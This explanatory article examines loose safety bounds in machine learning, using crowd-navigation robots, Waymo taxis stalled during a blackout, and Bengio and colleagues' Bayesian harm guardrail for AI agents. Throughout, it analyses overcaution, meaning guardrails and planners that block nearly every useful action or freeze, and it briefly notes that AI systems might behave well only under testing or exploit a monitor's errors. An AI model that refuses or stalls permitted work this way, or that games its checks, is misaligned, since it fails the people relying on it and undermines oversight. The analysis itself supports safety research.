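# Loose safety bounds in machine learning: useful caution or degenerate behaviour

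## What a loose safety bound is, and the two things it can produce

A safety bound is a computed limit on how bad the outcome of a system's behaviour can be. It may be an upper bound on the probability that a robot hits somebody, or a lower bound on the reward that a program will collect. Engineers use bounds because they usually cannot compute the true figure. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that deciding exactly whether a neural network always satisfies a given property is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly for every network. Practical methods instead compute an easier number that is certain to be at least as bad as the true figure.

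To provide that certainty, a loose bound overstates the risk. It may put the risk of a fairly safe action at several times its real value, and a system that obeys the bound will then avoid the action. Such caution can protect the system, especially in conditions its designers did not foresee. It can also make a robot freeze, or lead a program to give up its task or treat every situation alike. The problem arises in robot navigation, run-time guardrails, certified image classifiers and reinforcement learning (training a program by trial and error).

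### Soundness and looseness

A bound is sound if the true value always stays within it, given its assumptions. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, write this as an inequality. Let V be the worst violation of a safety requirement over some set of inputs, on a scale where the requirement holds if V is zero or less. A sound method outputs a number C such that V ≤ C in every case. If C is zero or less, the requirement holds. If C is above zero, the system may be unsafe, or it may be safe and the bound is too loose to show it, and C alone is not enough to tell which.

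The definition puts no limit on the gap between C and V, so "the probability of a collision is at most 100%" is a sound bound. A sound bound is loose if it is far from the true value and tight if it is close.

Soundness also depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook. Verification software treats a network's arithmetic as exact, but hardware rounds its results, and the rounding depends on the order of operations. In one common number format and rounding mode, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes out as 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes out as 1. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that change their behaviour in a particular computing environment, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. The slack in a loose bound does not reliably protect against this, because the deployed network can differ from the idealised one by any amount.

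Looseness often arises when a method adds up risks that overlap. Suppose a robot's path has 20 checkpoints, with a 1% chance of hitting a wall at each. The simplest sound estimate for the whole path is the sum, 20%. But if the same gust of wind would push the robot into the wall at all 20 checkpoints, the true figure is 1%. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, measured this effect in simulation. In one test environment, the planned paths had a true collision probability of 1.01% on average, while the summed estimate was about 22.7%. Adding checkpoints makes the estimate worse because the sum grows without limit, and with enough checkpoints every path appears too dangerous to allow.

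Overstatement can also compound over time. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, start from a safe policy (a rule for choosing actions) and let a new policy make any action at most α times as likely as the old one did. Over T steps, their bound on the probability of failure grows by a factor of α^T, because it allows for the new policy favouring harmful actions at every step. In a simulated navigation task with 21 steps, the bound was 0.009 at α = 1 and reached 1, which is uninformative, at about α = 1.25. Upper estimates of the failure probability from 1,000 test episodes stayed near 0.025 over the same range. A designer who required a bound of 0.1 or less would have to stop at α = 1.12, where the average trip had shortened only from 14.0 steps to 13.7.

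### Policies, rewards and costs

Many of the systems that need safety bounds choose actions one after another. For each state of the world, a policy gives an action or a probability for each possible action. A reward is a number that scores each step for progress on the task, and a cost is a separate number that scores it for harm. The standard model that keeps the two apart is the constrained Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, give the problem in the following form, shown here with a single cost:

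maximize over policies π: E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

subject to: E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ d

R is the reward and C the cost of moving from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁ by action aₜ. E is the average over everything that may happen under π. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, gives later steps less weight. The harm budget, also called the cost limit, is d.

The budget limits only the average cost per run. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process with a maximum temperature, where overheating incurs a high cost. Suppose each overheated step has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.1 per run and there is no discounting. A policy meets the budget if it overheats for one step in every tenth run, or for 100 steps in one run out of a thousand. Kushwaha and Biron therefore distinguish this model from two stronger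 requirements: a hard limit, which no step may break, and a chance constraint, which requires a whole run to stay within the safe states with at least a stated probability.

Designers estimate risks and costs under particular conditions, in a simulator or from recorded data. Off-distribution conditions are those that differ from training, such as a wet road for a car that practised on dry ones. A bound holds in them only if its assumptions do. For example, Gokavarapu and colleagues bound a model's error in new conditions by its error in the old ones plus ρ × L, where ρ is the largest shift in the inputs that the guarantee covers and L limits how sharply the error can change with the input. They also assume that the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same. A loose value of L inflates the bound for every shift up to ρ.

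### An example with three actions

Suppose a delivery robot faces a crowded hall, and its designers allow at most a 1% probability of harm. It can wait, move carefully or move fast.

| Action | Value | True risk | Threefold overstatement | Tenfold overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Careful | 6 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2% |
| Fast | 10 | 3% | 9% | 30% |

With exact risk figures, the robot moves carefully, because the fast action exceeds the limit and waiting is worth nothing. If the bound overstates every risk threefold, the robot makes the same choice, because the careful action is still within the limit. If the bound overstates every risk tenfold, the robot can only wait, and the value drops from 6 to 0.

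A bound that overstates the 0.2% risk by up to five times, to 1%, doesn't affect the robot's task, but a looser one stops the robot from doing it at all. We therefore can't predict much about behaviour from how loose a bound is unless we also know how close the useful actions are to the limit.

Janson and colleagues describe a similar pattern in path planning. Under the bell-curve noise in their model, a point with a tail probability of 0.01% is only about 20% farther from the mean than one with 0.1%. A planner that badly overestimates collision risk may therefore lose little, because staying slightly farther from obstacles sharply lowers the estimate. The loss becomes large when the extra distance rules out a whole class of routes, or every route to the goal.

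The step in the example is sharp because the limit applies to each action separately. Under an average budget, as in a constrained Markov decision process, the robot may mix its actions. With the tenfold bound, it could move carefully half the time and wait otherwise, for a computed risk of 1% and an average value of 3. With mixing, looseness also starts to reduce the average value earlier. With exact figures, the robot could move fast about 29% of the time and carefully otherwise, for an average value of 7.1, and the threefold bound reduces this to 6.2.

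### Three sources of overcaution

A robot may only ever wait for reasons other than a loose bound. Its specification may be oversized, meaning that it requires safety over a larger set of conditions than the task warrants. If the designers require the 1% limit to hold on ice too, where careful movement has a true risk of 1.5%, an indoor robot will wait even though its bound is exact. The harm budget may also be too strict. If the limit is 0.1% instead of 1%, the robot can only wait, even with exact figures. Designers can also set too high a penalty to subtract from the reward for each violation. Kushwaha and Biron warn that badly tuned penalties either fail to prevent violations or produce overly conservative policies.

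People often confuse a loose bound with an oversized specification or a strict budget because the resulting behaviour looks the same. A better computation fixes only the loose bound. An oversized specification has to be narrowed to a smaller set of conditions, and somebody has to decide that more harm is acceptable before a strict budget can be relaxed.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, had to make both kinds of choice for a small drone. They used a safety filter, which checks each command from the policy and replaces any unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The filter guards against every error in its model of the drone up to a chosen size. The largest error in their data for the real drone was 0.1267, but the data held many outliers, so they guarded against errors only up to 0.0515. This requires less margin but leaves the outliers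 outside the guarantee. In simulation, they also varied the penalty for violations during ordinary training. A penalty of 0.1 gave the best return, 210.3 out of a possible 250. A penalty of 1 gave 199.1, and above 1 the training did not converge. The spread within each setting was about 15 points, so the failure to converge is much stronger evidence than the drop from 210.3 to 199.1.

### Bounds at run time and bounds in training

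A run-time bound acts on a finished system without changing its policy, so the old behaviour returns if the bound is removed. Most run-time filters replace actions, but some alter what the policy observes. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes a filter for small unmanned aircraft that gives the policy a worst-case view of nearby traffic when satellite positioning is poor. The aircraft then slow down earlier and more often, even when the true situation may not require it.

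A bound used in training becomes part of the score the learner is trained to improve, or part of its training environment. The learner adapts to the bound, so the bound's faults can become part of the policy. In the drone simulations of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, a policy trained without the safety filter scored 222.1 on its own and 200.2 when the filter was added afterwards. A policy trained with the filter and a small penalty for each correction scored 212.6 with the filter and 11.2 without it, because it relied on the corrections. With a penalty a hundred times larger, the average return was 210.7 with or without the filter, but the drone still broke its limits when the filter was removed.

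Filtering need not reduce performance in itself. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider a filter that blocks an action only if it would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe indefinitely. They prove that a learner trained and used with such a filter can match the reward of the best safe policy in the long run. This guarantee does not cover a filter that confines the learner to a smaller set.

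### Useful caution and degenerate behaviour

Useful caution means giving up some reward in dangerous situations and little in harmless ones. Degenerate behaviour means giving up the task, or the ability to tell situations apart, without a matching gain in safety. To distinguish them, a tester must measure the harm avoided and the reward lost in both dangerous and harmless situations. Measuring harm alone is not enough, because in the example a robot that always waits has a perfect safety record, even though waiting is a null action, one that does nothing towards the task.

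In the crowded hall, the tenfold bound lowers the true risk from 0.2% to zero and the value from 6 to 0. The designers had accepted risks of up to 1%, so the robot gives up its whole task for a reduction in risk that they did not require. In an empty hall, careful movement has a true risk of 0.08% and fast movement 0.1%. Under the threefold bound, the robot moves fast in the empty hall and carefully in the crowded one, which is useful caution. Under a twentyfold bound, it waits in both halls, so its behaviour no longer depends on whether people are present.

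New situations are harder to judge because the training and the bound may not cover them. The system may become more careful only where there is new danger, everywhere, or not at all. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, argue that extra caution reduces performance without improving safety when a filter's assumptions hold. If those assumptions fail, there is no guarantee, and a wider margin may or may not help.

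The researchers tested this on a simulated racing car. Their filter limited how much of its remaining distance to the track boundary the car could use up in one step. A strict version allowed 8%, a lenient version allowed 55%, and a third varied the limit according to how familiar the policy's sensor readings were. When the road grip matched the filter's assumption, every version completed all 60 laps, and the strict one took about a second longer per lap than the others. The researchers then cut the grip from 1.05 to 0.6 without changing the filter's model. The lenient version crashed in 10 of 60 laps. The strict and variable versions completed every lap, and the variable version was half a second faster than the strict one.

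The strict version drove cautiously everywhere, which did protect the car. The variable version seems to have driven cautiously only where there was danger, but its measure of familiarity could not detect grip. It responded to sharp corners because the policy had not practised them, and these happened to be where poor grip was dangerous. On a familiar bend that had turned slippery, it might have given no warning until the car was already sliding.

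## A robot that stops in a crowd because every path looks unsafe

Like the delivery robot in the example, a robot moving among people can stop because the computed risk of every useful action is over the limit. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. When a crowd is complex enough, the planner (the program that chooses the robot's path) rates every way forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although a safe path usually exists.

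Vague predictions of where people will walk can stop a robot by making open gaps look blocked. Trautman and Krause instead attribute the problem to planners that ignore how people make room for one another. More precise predictions of each person's path would fix only the first problem.

### How the gaps close

Many planners predict each pedestrian separately. They estimate a person's position and velocity from recent measurements, assume that the person keeps walking the same way, and allow for unknown changes of speed and direction. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives the standard formula for how the uncertainty develops:

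Σₜ₊₁ = A Σₜ Aᵀ + F W Fᵀ

Σ is the spread of the person's possible positions and velocities, A moves the estimate one step ahead, and F W Fᵀ is the extra spread from unknown accelerations. Measurements would shrink the spread, but the planner has none from the future, so uncertainty grows with every step it looks ahead. A cautious planner surrounds each predicted position with a region that very probably contains the person, and it accepts a path only if the robot stays clear of every region at every moment.

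Suppose two people stand 3 m apart, measured between their centres, and the robot needs a passage 0.6 m wide. Each person's region starts with a radius of 0.3 m and grows by 0.3 m per second of look-ahead. After t seconds, the free width in metres is

3 − 2 × (0.3 + 0.3t) = 2.4 − 0.6t

The free width falls to 0.6 m after 3 seconds, and beyond that the planner treats the gap as closed. If the regions grow twice as fast, the free width is 2.4 − 1.2t and the gap closes after 1.5 seconds. At the slower rate, a robot moving at 0.3 m/s covers 0.9 m before the gap closes, so the planner treats any gap farther away than that as closed by the time the robot arrives. If everybody in the hall stands 3 m apart, all the gaps close at the same moment and the planner finds no path through the crowd, even if nobody has moved.

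This part of the problem comes from loose bounds and has a fairly simple fix. Trautman describes work by Du Toit and Burdick that keeps each region the size of the measurement error, on the grounds that the robot will measure and plan again before it reaches anybody. With a constant radius of 0.3 m, the gap in the example stays 2.4 m wide and the robot can go through.

### Why sharper predictions are not enough

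Now suppose the two people walk towards the robot side by side, with their centres 0.8 m apart, and the planner has an exact prediction of their paths. The free width is 0.2 m, so the robot has to go around them, or stop if there are walls on both sides. If each person moved 0.2 m to the side, as people in corridors commonly do, the passage would be 0.6 m wide. The planner misses this option because it treats their paths as fixed, whatever the robot does.

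Trautman generalizes the argument with a cost function that adds the length of the robot's path to penalties for collisions. Even if the planner is given everyone's path in advance, it has to fit the robot into the remaining space. As more people enter a fixed area, that space fills up and the total for even the best path grows without limit. Uncertainty about where people will go makes this worse. Better individual predictions therefore can't prevent freezing once the crowd is dense enough.

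Trautman and Krause claim that individual prediction and its uncertainty have "little to do with" the problem, but the argument does not show this at ordinary densities. Trautman accepts that reducing the uncertainty works in crowds below some threshold density, and the proof gives no figure for that threshold.

Their own planner predicts the robot and the people together. It draws possible paths for everybody separately, and then gives each combination of paths a weight that falls when any two of them come too close. For each pair and each moment, the weight includes the factor

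1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α the strength of the repulsion. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 at zero distance, 0.40 at distance h and 0.87 at 2h. Combinations in which people and robot all give way a little keep most of their weight, and the robot follows its own part of the most probable combination.

Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that everyone gives way to the robot, because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. The joint model still assumes some cooperation. If someone keeps walking straight, new measurements should gradually outweigh that assumption and make the robot go around. But assuming cooperation can understate a risk, whereas ignoring cooperation usually overstates it.

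### Looseness or a wrong model?

Ignoring cooperation also makes the computed risk too high, so either fault can cause the same overcaution. To separate them, we can look at a noncooperative planner that Trautman tested. It used only each person's most probable path, with no allowance for uncertainty around it, so growing regions can't explain its detours.

In a first test, the researchers replayed video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich. They gave each planner the start and goal of a person who had walked through the crowd, and compared the paths over 10 runs. Trautman's figures for the individual runs give an average path length of 403 pixels for the noncooperative planner, 378 for the pedestrians and 370 for the cooperative planner. The noncooperative planner usually went around the outside of the crowd. Its closest approach to anyone averaged 28 pixels, compared with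 23 for the cooperative planner, but in one run it came within 8 pixels of someone, the closest approach of all. Trautman counted distances above 13 pixels, about the width of a person's shoulders, as safe.

The missing cooperation is therefore enough by itself to cause overcautious detours. However, the people in the video had made room for a human and could not react to a robot, so the test only shows which planner anticipated the opening. Trautman did not test a noncooperative planner that used the full uncertainty, arguing that it would do even worse, so the test also doesn't measure how much more freezing the growing regions would have caused.

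### The cafeteria experiments

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a robot among lunchtime customers in a Caltech cafeteria. The robot had to cross 6 m of a busy 20 m² area between the food counters, at no more than 0.3 m/s. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, and the planners accounted for the five people most likely to collide with the robot. The researchers attempted around 800 runs over about three months and collected 488, including 85 in which a person steered the robot by remote control.

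An operator followed the robot and stopped it if a collision seemed imminent, meaning that the robot was within 1 m of a person or wall and nothing was being done to avoid contact. These runs counted as unsafe. The noncooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of its runs, over three times the rate of the better cooperative planner.

That comparison is biased in favour of the cooperative planners because they faced fewer dense crowds. Trautman's figures give the results by crowd density, so we can estimate how each planner would have done with the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds. The last column of the table shows these estimates.

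| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe with the same mix of crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, one goal per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% | 32% |

On this estimate, the best planner halves unsafe runs, which is still a large effect. Allowing for several possible goals, such as the pizza counter or the soda fountain, improves the prediction of each person's path and accounts for about 10 percentage points. The noncooperative planner also allowed for several goals and was still the worst of the three. Some density groups contain fewer than 10 runs, so the adjusted figures are rough. The operator also knew which planner was running and had to judge when to stop it.

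The noncooperative planner was more cautious in that it avoided the crowd, but this made it less safe. It tended to creep along the walls, and the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them. In an open square, the same detours might have been harmless. The cooperative planners went through the middle, where people could see the robot coming and make room. But they were also unsafe in most runs above about 0.8 people per square metre, when the crowd was nearly shoulder to shoulder.

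A fourth planner moved the robot straight towards the goal at the highest speed with an acceptable collision risk, and stopped it if no speed was acceptable. The planner looked only half a second ahead, so its regions had little time to grow. Trautman and colleagues report that it was always safe, but that it could not get through crowds with an average density above 0.55 people per square metre and waited for them to thin out.

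Caution did make this planner safer, unlike the one that stayed close to the walls. But the human drivers also never needed an emergency stop, and they were faster than every planner at all densities, so much of the waiting was probably unnecessary. Stopping may even have prolonged the wait. The researchers note that people find a motionless robot hard to interpret, and that the cooperative robot made its intentions clearer by turning on the spot to look for a way through.

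### Newer planners

Recent work treats both causes of freezing as unsolved. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) set the size of the uncertainty regions by conformal prediction, which uses past forecasting errors to make the regions contain the true positions at a chosen rate. They warn that a planner that must always stay outside such regions may find no path.

The method's bound can become looser in a crowd because the method combines the errors for all tracked people into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares, and bases every person's margin on that number. If nine people are each 0.2 m from their predicted positions, the combined error is 0.6 m. A 0.6 m margin covers each person's error but is three times as large as necessary.

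To keep the robot from freezing, Guo and colleagues let the planner consider paths that enter the regions, at a penalty, and then check the result against the full margins. If the path fails, the robot tries a short list of cautious moves, then brakes if those fail too. Braking may also fail the check, since somebody could walk into a stationary robot. The guarantee on how often the robot comes too close to people weakens with every step at which no move passes, so it is weakest in the crowds where it matters most.

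*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) addresses the missing cooperation more directly. Its method plans a path, recalculates the uncertainty about people's movements given that path, and repeats. It can still fail to find a feasible plan, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

Other researchers train a policy by trial and error instead, although such policies can also learn to stand still. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained one in simulation with 11 to 16 pedestrians in a 3 m by 3 m arena and tested it with up to 21. They reduced the penalty for closeness as the crowd grew, because a penalty summed over more neighbours would otherwise outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. The robot reached its goal in over 99% of test runs, so it had largely overcome freezing, even in crowds denser than those it had trained on. It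 did so without a collision in only 86% of runs, which is far from safe enough for use among people. ORCA, a standard geometric planner, remained very safe but froze much more often.

### Driverless taxis in a blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests backed up, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer.

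The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo's data for the state regulator showed 1,593 robotaxi stoppages during the December power outage in San Francisco. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each lasted at least two minutes. Just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says workers had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

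Unlike the freezing robot, the cars were waiting for permission and had not necessarily rated every path as unsafe. But the rule had a similar fault, because it treated each car's decision separately. One car waiting for a short check does little harm, but hundreds of cars sending requests at once can overload the people who answer them and block the roads. The stopped cars also put people outside them at risk, so standing still was not a harmless null action. Waymo has since changed its system to notify the whole fleet of an outage, and Wang reports that cars can then cross dark intersections without requesting help.

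That change covers one kind of emergency. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Refusing to drive into deep water may well be useful caution, but a car that stops in the traffic lane still blocks everyone behind it.

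## A guardrail that assumes the most cautious plausible theory

An AI agent with access to a company's computers can cause many kinds of harm. Several theories may plausibly explain the agent's data, and an action that is harmless under one may be disastrous under another. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) proposes a guardrail for this problem. The guardrail computes an upper bound on the probability of harm for each action the agent proposes, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

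The check happens at run time because tests before release cover only a sample of situations. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (Bengio, 2024) adds that an AI system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

### How the guardrail works

In this proposal, a theory is a complete probabilistic account of how the agent's observations arise, and it also gives a probability of harm for each action in each context. The designers start with a list of theories, which may be infinite, and a prior probability for each. As observations come in, Bayes' rule turns the priors into posterior probabilities by multiplying each theory's prior by the probability of the observations under that theory, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

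The posterior average estimates an action's risk by weighting each theory's harm probability by that theory's posterior. This average can be low even if the action is very dangerous under one plausible theory, so the researchers propose two more cautious rules.

The single-theory rule selects the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. It then uses that theory's harm probability as the bound, without multiplying it by the posterior.

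The shortlist rule ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest harm probability given by any theory on the shortlist. A lower α keeps more theories, which makes the bound more cautious.

Under both rules, the guardrail rejects the action if the bound is above a threshold C. The drone's safety filter replaced an unsafe command with a safe one, but this guardrail only rejects, so the agent has to find another action or stop.

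### An example with three theories

Suppose an agent tidying a server proposes to delete a folder, and C is 10%. The agent checks the access log and finds that no program opened the folder last week. The probability of this finding is 90% if the folder is unused, 60% if programs use it occasionally and 10% if it is an essential backup.

| Theory | Harm if deleted | Posterior before check | Product before | Posterior after check | Product after |
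|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | 1% | 70% | 0.7% | 80.3% | 0.8% |
| Occasionally used | 5% | 25% | 1.25% | 19.1% | 0.96% |
| Essential backup | 80% | 5% | 4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Before the check, the posterior average is the sum of the products, about 6%, which is low enough to allow the deletion. The single-theory rule selects the backup theory because its product is the largest, so the bound is 80% and the guardrail blocks the deletion. That bound is exact if the folder is a backup, in which case the average is far too low, but it is 80 times the true risk if the folder is unused.

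After the check, the average falls to 2.3%. The backup theory no longer has the largest product, so the bound drops from 80% to 5% and the guardrail allows the agent to delete the folder. The shortlist rule gives the same two bounds if α is 0.01. If α is 0.001, the backup theory stays on the shortlist and the guardrail still blocks the deletion.

### Independent data

The first theorem covers the single-theory rule and assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like repeated throws of the same die. It also assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero and that no two theories describe the same distribution. The posterior of the true theory then approaches 1, so from some point on it is the most probable theory.

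The bound holds from that point on. Let w and h be the posterior and harm probability of the theory that the rule picks, and w\* and h\* those of the true theory. The rule picks the theory with the largest product of the two, so wh ≥ w\*h\*. If w\* is at least w, then h must be at least h\*.

The theorem doesn't specify how much data this takes, and until there is enough, the bound can be too low. If the folder in the example is a backup after all, the log was misleading, and the bound of 5% is far below the true risk of 80%.

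The rule's bound can also stay loose however much data there is, and the problem is worst for the safest actions. Suppose an action has no risk under the true theory, and a rival theory with a posterior of one in a million gives it a 90% risk. The true theory's product of posterior and risk is zero, so the rule picks the rival and the bound is 90%. If the true risk were 0.001%, the true theory's product would be larger than the rival's and the bound would be exact. The guardrail would therefore block the harmless action and allow the slightly risky one.

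### Dependent data

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. The true theory may then never become the most probable. For example, two theories might disagree only about the first observation. If that observation favours the false theory, no later observation can correct the error.

The second theorem relies on a weaker fact: the posterior of the true theory is unlikely to collapse. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times its prior. The shortlist rule therefore keeps the true theory at every step, with the same probability, if

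α < δ × (prior of the true theory)

The bound then holds for every action from the first step, even if the data are not independent. The true theory must still be on the list.

But the shortlist can become very long. If the true theory has a prior of 0.1% and the designers want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.00005. A theory with a posterior of one in 10,000 stays on the shortlist and can block an action by itself. The designers also don't know the true theory's prior, because they don't know which theory is true.

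A long shortlist can also protect against dangers that have never occurred. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts actual harm with one that predicts recorded harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the recording system works, so no data from that period can separate them. With a low enough α, both very probably stay on the shortlist. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper, even though the agent has never seen an example.

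### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested the guardrails on a bandit, a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. There were 10 options, each with a known set of up to 10 features. An option's average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists served as a theory, and all had the same prior. The agent chose partly at random but favoured options with a higher expected reward.

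If a single reward went above a limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was about the average reward of a typical best option. This made the most rewarding options the most dangerous, to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasted up to 25 choices and also ended early if the guardrail rejected all 10 options.

The researchers compared their two rules with the posterior average and with a guardrail that was given the true risk. The table shows the results over 10,000 episodes.

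| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True risk | Near zero at strict thresholds, frequent at C = 10% | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | None at strict thresholds, frequent at looser ones | Generally lower than with the true risk |
| Shortlist, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely rejects an action | Higher, until early explosions reduce it at C = 10% |
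| Shortlist, middling α | Similar to the posterior average | Similar to the posterior average |
| Shortlist, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every action |
| Single theory | Similar to the shortlist with α near 0 | Similar to the shortlist with α near 0 |

Two of the guardrails therefore blocked nearly everything, and the shortlist rule with α near 0 did so even at looser thresholds. Explosions were frequent at C = 10% even when the guardrail used the true risk, because the threshold applies to each choice separately. Over twenty-five choices, a 10% risk per choice gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion, and even a 1% risk gives a 22% chance.

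This extreme caution looks degenerate. At strict thresholds, the posterior average already prevented every explosion, so a more cautious rule could not improve on it. At looser thresholds, the cautious rules prevented explosions, but a designer could have done the same by lowering C and keeping the average.

However, the test favours the average because the researchers drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. The average was therefore exactly the right probability given the evidence. A cautious bound should help most when the prior is wrong, and the experiment didn't cover that case.

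The settings that allow useful action also have little theoretical support. With a prior of 1/1,024 for each list, the theorem guarantees that the bound holds in at least a fraction 1 − 1,024α of cases, and this fraction reaches zero when α is about 0.001. In a separate run without blocking, the bound held much more often than the theorem guarantees at larger values of α. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, the bound was usually below 50% when α was large. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, where an error matters less.

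### Unfamiliar situations

In an unfamiliar situation, the agent has little relevant evidence, so many theories remain plausible. Suppose there are 1,000 equally probable theories, and an action has a 90% risk under 20 of them and none under the rest. The posterior average risk is 1.8%, but the single-theory rule gives a bound of 90%. The shortlist rule with α at 0.001 keeps all 1,000 theories, so it also gives a bound of 90%.

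With α at 0.1, the shortlist holds only 10 theories, because an eleventh would have 1/11 of the combined posterior, which is below α. If the rule breaks ties at random, there is an 82% chance that all 20 alarming theories are missing and the bound is zero. A higher α can thus remove the protection when the agent knows least, while a very low α gives the worst case under any theory on the list.

A low α makes the guardrail stricter where evidence is scarce, whether or not there is any danger. This is useful caution if unfamiliar situations are more dangerous and the agent can still gather evidence. In the folder example, reading the log was a safe way to learn. If the guardrail also blocks every informative action, the posterior can't change, so the agent stays blocked.

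Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The idea comes from Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which studies an idealized agent that plans for the worst case over a set of world models. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent may defer to a mentor at any step. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. But the mentor has to know how to act safely in the new situation, and the proof assumes the agent has unlimited computing power.

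*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the wider plan for such guardrails, suggests an even simpler form of caution. Because a conditional probability is undefined when its premise has zero probability, the guardrail could reject questions whose premise is extremely improbable, especially if harm could result. This avoids meaningless estimates, but it could also stop the agent from acting in a rare emergency.

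### Objections and replies

Both theorems fail if the true theory is missing from the list. Bengio and colleagues give an example with a fair coin and only two theories, one in which heads is more likely and one in which tails is. The posterior never settles and comes arbitrarily close to certainty in each theory infinitely often. To avoid this, they assume a sufficiently broad prior. But spreading the prior over more theories usually leaves less for the true one, which requires a lower α and makes the bound looser. They also suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what might go wrong, but leave this to future work.

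Another objection is that nobody can compute exact posteriors over realistic theories. The researchers propose training a neural network to approximate them, and Bengio argues that more computing power would bring the estimates closer to the true posteriors and could tighten the bounds. That would reduce approximation errors, but the folder example and the bandit both use exact posteriors and still produce very loose bounds. The researchers also warn that an agent might learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

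The researchers accept that the bounds may be too loose to permit useful action, and they list overcaution as the first open problem. They note that however large the dataset, an action may look harmful under some simple theory that fits it. The mentor is the only way they offer to limit how much this would hamper the agent.

A later version of the guardrail, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), if the system releases a prediction with the log-odds if it abstains. The system abstains if releasing the prediction would raise the log-odds by a set amount or more. This removes one source of overcaution. If the probability of harm is 12% whatever the system does, a fixed limit of 10% blocks everything, while the new rule blocks nothing. The new rule can also be stricter than the fixed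 limit. An action that raises the risk from 0.01% to 1% stays below the 10% limit but increases the log-odds by 4.6.

The new guardrail also replaces the most cautious theory with an approximate posterior average plus a safety margin. The paper recommends abstaining when uncertainty is large, so overcaution could return in unfamiliar situations. Its main safety theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data. It also assumes that abstaining is the conservative choice, which was not true of the driverless taxis that blocked San Francisco's streets. The researchers say that designers of agents need to provide a conservative default action.

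Tests of simpler guardrails suggest that better theory may not be enough. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) studied language-model agents with guardrails that have no Bayesian bound but use a world model to predict the consequences of actions. Relying more on the predictions did not steadily improve safety. Using them to constrain the agents' actions sometimes helped, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and the constraint could reduce how many tasks the agents completed.

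## Image classifiers trained on the loosest bounds

Researchers often train image classifiers with a loose bound instead of using one at run time. This makes the classifiers much easier to certify, but can also make them much worse at recognising ordinary images.

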